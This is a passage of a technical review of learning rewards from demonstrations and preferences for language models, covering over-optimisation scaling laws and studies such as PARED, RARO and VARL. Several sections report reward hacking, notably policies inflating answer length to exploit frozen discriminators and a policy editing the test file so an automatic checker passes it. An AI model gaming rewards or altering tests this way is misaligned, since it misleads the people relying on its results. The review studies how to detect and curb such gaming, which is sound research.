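Benchmarks compare a learned reward with somebody's judgement of the answers. In a stricter test, researchers take a model trained on a known reward and check whether a learner can recover that reward from the model's answers.

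Li, Zeng and colleagues ran such an experiment on IMDb film reviews. The true reward was the output of DistilBERT-IMDb, a classifier that scores how positive a review is. They trained a language model on this reward, saved a copy every 500 steps, and had each copy complete a set of reviews. They used the completions with the highest true rewards as demonstrations and those with low and medium rewards as comparisons.

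AIHF and standard RLHF then each learned a reward and a policy from 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons. Both policies completed new reviews, which the researchers scored with the learned rewards and the true one. The distribution of AIHF's scores closely matched that of the true scores, while RLHF's matched poorly. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that AIHF's reward model can correctly evaluate what its final policy writes.

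That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Suppose three reviews have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and their learned rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The two distributions are identical, but the learned reward ranks the reviews in reverse order. The correlation between each review's true and learned rewards, or the share of review pairs that both rewards rank the same way, would have been a better measure.

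A poor match with the classifier doesn't prove that a reward is wrong. RLHF's reward model wasn't trained to match the classifier's zero point or scale, so some of the mismatch may arise because different rewards can fit the same preferences, not because the model failed to learn which reviews are positive.

AIHF's demonstrations don't show the true scale of the reward either. The researchers selected the answers with the highest rewards, so good answers are more common in the demonstrations than among the model's own choices. A learner that doesn't account for this selection will tend to overestimate the differences in reward between good and bad reviews, unless its temperature happens to offset the error.

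The choice of data also gave AIHF's reward an advantage. The best reviews appeared only among the demonstrations, so RLHF's reward model learned only from comparisons of the low and medium ones. It then scored reviews from a policy trained on the best examples. Even a preference model that had learned its comparisons perfectly might have scored those reviews inaccurately, because its training data contained none like them. The experiment supports adding demonstrations when the comparisons lack good answers, but a few comparisons between the best reviews might have helped just as much.

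## What happens when a language model is trained hard against either kind of reward?

Best-of-N selection puts little pressure on a reward because it only chooses among answers the model might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model over hundreds or thousands of steps to produce answers with a higher learned reward, and the model can end up writing answers it would almost never have written before. The reward model's training data may contain nothing like these answers. If the reward model scores them wrongly, the learned reward can keep rising while the answers' true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

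Developers usually limit this with a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, typically the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The policy then maximises the average of

learned reward − κ × log(π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt))

where π_ref is the reference model and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was costs 0.46. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which researchers also use to measure how hard somebody has optimised. Best-of-N selection produces a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

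### The curve for preference reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as the divergence grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the original.

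With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

- best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-N selection is 0.75 at a divergence of 1, peaks at 1 when the divergence reaches 4, and returns to zero at a divergence of 16. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

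Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. The drift penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but it didn't raise the true reward at any given divergence, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

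Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes of the gap between learned and true reward: random error, and answers outside the range of the training data. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Then only half of any increase in the learned reward is an increase in the true reward. Noise like this slows the gains but can't reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the second cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond the point where length helps.

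### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain in true reward ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Their argument treats training as a selection problem. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. The best of n independent answers is then, on average, at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those. A separate argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, however good the data are.

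Extra data helps little because the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The logarithm also gives a rule for setting the drift penalty, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Drifting further risks over-optimisation with no prospect of real improvement.

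In this theory, knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of similar answers, whereas a real reward model generalises. The formula nevertheless explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs used to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This study and the one by Gao and colleagues fitted curves only to rewards learned from comparisons, not from demonstrations.

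### A demonstration-based reward with eight features

Wiliński and colleagues did train policies hard against a reward learned from demonstrations. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces every answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns on a scale of 1 to 10
- the shares of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds from the words in the answers
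- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. It estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration, and the reward is log D. Every term involves named features, so a developer can look up what raises the reward.

GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice, once for adults and once for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with or without supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained policy's answers with the original Qwen model's on 400 new prompts for each audience. The win rates below exclude ties.

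The researchers tested two versions of the reward. In one, they fitted the discriminator to the demonstrations and the starting model's answers, then froze it. In the other, they kept refitting it during the 1,250 training steps, with half the weight on the original data and half on recent answers and matching demonstrations.

They monitored the discriminator by measuring its *AUC* (area under the curve) on held-out data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the policy. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for policies that started from the fine-tuned model.

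| Measure | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC at the last check | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

An AUC of 0.076 means that the reward scored the policy's answer above GPT-5.1's demonstration in about 92% of pairs, even though it was supposed to measure resemblance to GPT-5.1. The judge rated the policy's answers much less favorably than the reward did. Fine-tuning alone had reached a win rate of 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward undid much of the improvement from fine-tuning. When the judge compared the two trained policies directly, the one trained on the refitted reward won 84.2% of the untied pairs.

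For adults, the frozen discriminator had weights of +2.57 on length and +2.75 on length squared, so the policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers. Leaving aside length's interactions with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the estimated odds that GPT-5.1 wrote it more than tenfold.

This frozen reward probably contained little real information from the start. After fine-tuning, the policy's answers resembled the demonstrations so closely on the eight features that the AUC started at about 0.52. The demonstrations weren't longer on average either, at 532 tokens. *Inverse-RLignment* identifies this pairing, demonstrations against a fine-tuned model's answers, as the riskiest. When training started from the original Qwen model, whose answers were much easier to tell apart from GPT-5.1's, the frozen reward caused no such growth in length. The win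 rates were then 67.0% with the frozen reward and 72.1% with the refitted one, and a direct comparison of the two policies was inconclusive.

Removing the length feature worked almost as well as refitting and takes less work, but somebody has to know which feature to remove, while refitting doesn't require anyone to predict the shortcut. A neural network that takes the whole answer as input also has no length feature to delete.

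It's less clear why the refitted policy did so much better than fine-tuning alone. Closer imitation of the eight features doesn't explain the gain, because the distance between the policy's answers and the demonstrations, measured across all eight, roughly tripled during training, even though the AUC stayed near 0.5. The confidence intervals account for the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so another run could give a somewhat different gap.

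### The DPO baseline contains no human preferences

PARED also did better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which might seem to favour demonstrations over preferences. The table gives the win rates of two fine-tuned policies, each against its own original model.

| Further training | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
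| PARED, refitted | 85.8% | 61.8% |

But in each pair that DPO learned from, the "preferred" answer was GPT-5.1's demonstration and the "rejected" one was a saved answer from Qwen. Nobody judged which was better. DPO therefore used the same demonstrations as PARED in another form. It also trained for 250 steps on fixed pairs, while PARED trained for 1,250 steps on fresh answers. The result compares two ways of using demonstrations, and neither involves a reward model trained on human preferences.

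DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

The Gemma results are another reason for caution about PARED, because maximising the two quality scores worked much better than learning from demonstrations how to weight all eight features.

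### Critics that read the whole answer

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast between frozen and updated rewards with a neural discriminator. The discriminator learned to score demonstrations written by GPT-5-Chat above a smaller model's answers. After about 300 steps of training against a frozen discriminator, the smaller model was exploiting it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the researchers kept updating the discriminator, they saw no sign of exploitation over thousands of steps.

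That discriminator used the Bradley–Terry formula, as preference reward models do. It differed only in the source of its labels, since the demonstration always counted as the better answer. Training against the frozen reward led to ever longer answers, which is also the kind of failure Gao and colleagues describe for preference reward models.

Updating the learned reward during training may not be enough on its own. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports that answers grew much longer under standard adversarial training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which of the learner's answers should train the discriminator, and adds persistent comparisons to make the learned reward more stable.

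Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, teach reasoning using a critic that is updated during training. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns full reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and partial reward for a tie. A critic that saw one answer at a time could only guess once the policy matched the expert, a problem GAIL's discriminator also has.

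The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and, where possible, with reinforcement learning from an automatic checker's verdicts. The poetry figures are win rates against the expert's poems, as judged by GPT-5.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning | RARO | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
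| DeepMath (general mathematics) | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

In the two mathematical tasks, accuracy measures the true reward, because a checker can verify the answers. Optimising a learned critic clearly improved accuracy on both, and on Countdown it worked almost as well as optimising the true reward itself. However, Cai and colleagues report the version of each policy that did best on validation questions, which would hide any later decline. They do show one DeepMath run in which the validation reward kept growing.

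When the critic was trained only on new answers, without a store of answers from earlier in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath dropped from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. The main ablations don't include a frozen critic, so they don't show how much of RARO's success came from updating the critic.

### Adding demonstrations to an imperfect checker

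An automatic checker can also be open to exploitation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, studied arithmetic puzzles in which the model has to return a solution along with an unchanged file of tests. The checker runs the returned tests, so the model can pass by editing them. The researchers' method, VARL, multiplies the checker's verdict by the score of a discriminator that they keep updating:

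reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

When Damani and colleagues trained the policy on the checker alone, it cheated in more than 96% of its answers at every strength of drift penalty they tried. They explain that a cheating answer can reuse many of the words and patterns of an honest one, so it needn't drift much. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

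Cheating appeared briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost nothing. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. The language model o4-mini had written the demonstrations, and about 10% of them contained cheating, so a policy that matched them exactly would have cheated ten times as often as this one did.

Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them matters when honest answers often fail. Suppose honest answers pass 20% of the time and have a discriminator score of 0.5, while cheating answers always pass but have a discriminator score of 0.02. Adding the scores would give honest answers an average reward of 0.7 and cheating answers 1.02. Multiplying them would give honest answers 0.1 and cheating answers 0.02. In the experiments, adding the scores did worse than multiplying them on these puzzles, but made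 little difference when the task was fixing bugs in code.

An updated discriminator can still depend on a superficial feature. Damani and colleagues also trained a model to write stories, and when the updated discriminator was given the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories swung widely during training rather than growing steadily. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable.

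### Does refitting help preference reward models too?

Unlike a conventional preference reward model, PARED's refitted reward used demonstrations and was regularly updated on the policy's latest answers. The frozen version used the same demonstrations and failed, so the updates must account for most of the difference. A developer can also update a preference reward model by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers.

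Gao and colleagues predicted in 2022 that this would help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra gain in true reward of

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be added together. The formula also cannot hold when the stages become very short.

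Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, in place of human judges. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round as the learned rewards came closer to the true one. The gains levelled off after three rounds for most variants, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation after four.

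Old data mattered here too, as training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of combining them. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round was also safest, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

| Source of the reward | Frozen | Updated during training |
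|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Answers grow to 1,480 tokens (Wiliński and colleagues) or up to 1,300 (Ye and colleagues) | Length stays near 648 tokens (Wiliński and colleagues); no exploitation seen over thousands of steps (Ye and colleagues) |
| Preferences | True reward rises, then falls (Gao and colleagues) | Over-optimisation shrinks but remains after four rounds (Wolf and colleagues) |

Both kinds of reward fail when frozen and improve with updates, as the columns show. The over-optimisation remaining in the bottom right isn't good evidence that preferences are worse, because Wolf and colleagues used much smaller language models and updated their reward model only four times, while PARED's discriminator had well over a thousand opportunities to update. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would update both kinds of reward equally often for the same policy and prompts.

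A reward learned from demonstrations is much easier to update frequently, because nobody has to judge the policy's new answers. Demonstrations may therefore have a practical advantage during training, even if a frozen reward learned from them is no more robust than one learned from preferences.

That advantage is limited because a discriminator, unlike a judge's comparisons, can't direct the policy beyond the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues overcome this limit on tasks with a checker, which provides a separate measure of success.

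Updating the reward also doesn't make it safe to reuse. PARED's final discriminator, like GAIL's, barely separates the policy's answers from the demonstrations. If a developer froze it and continued training, the policy could start learning shortcuts again.
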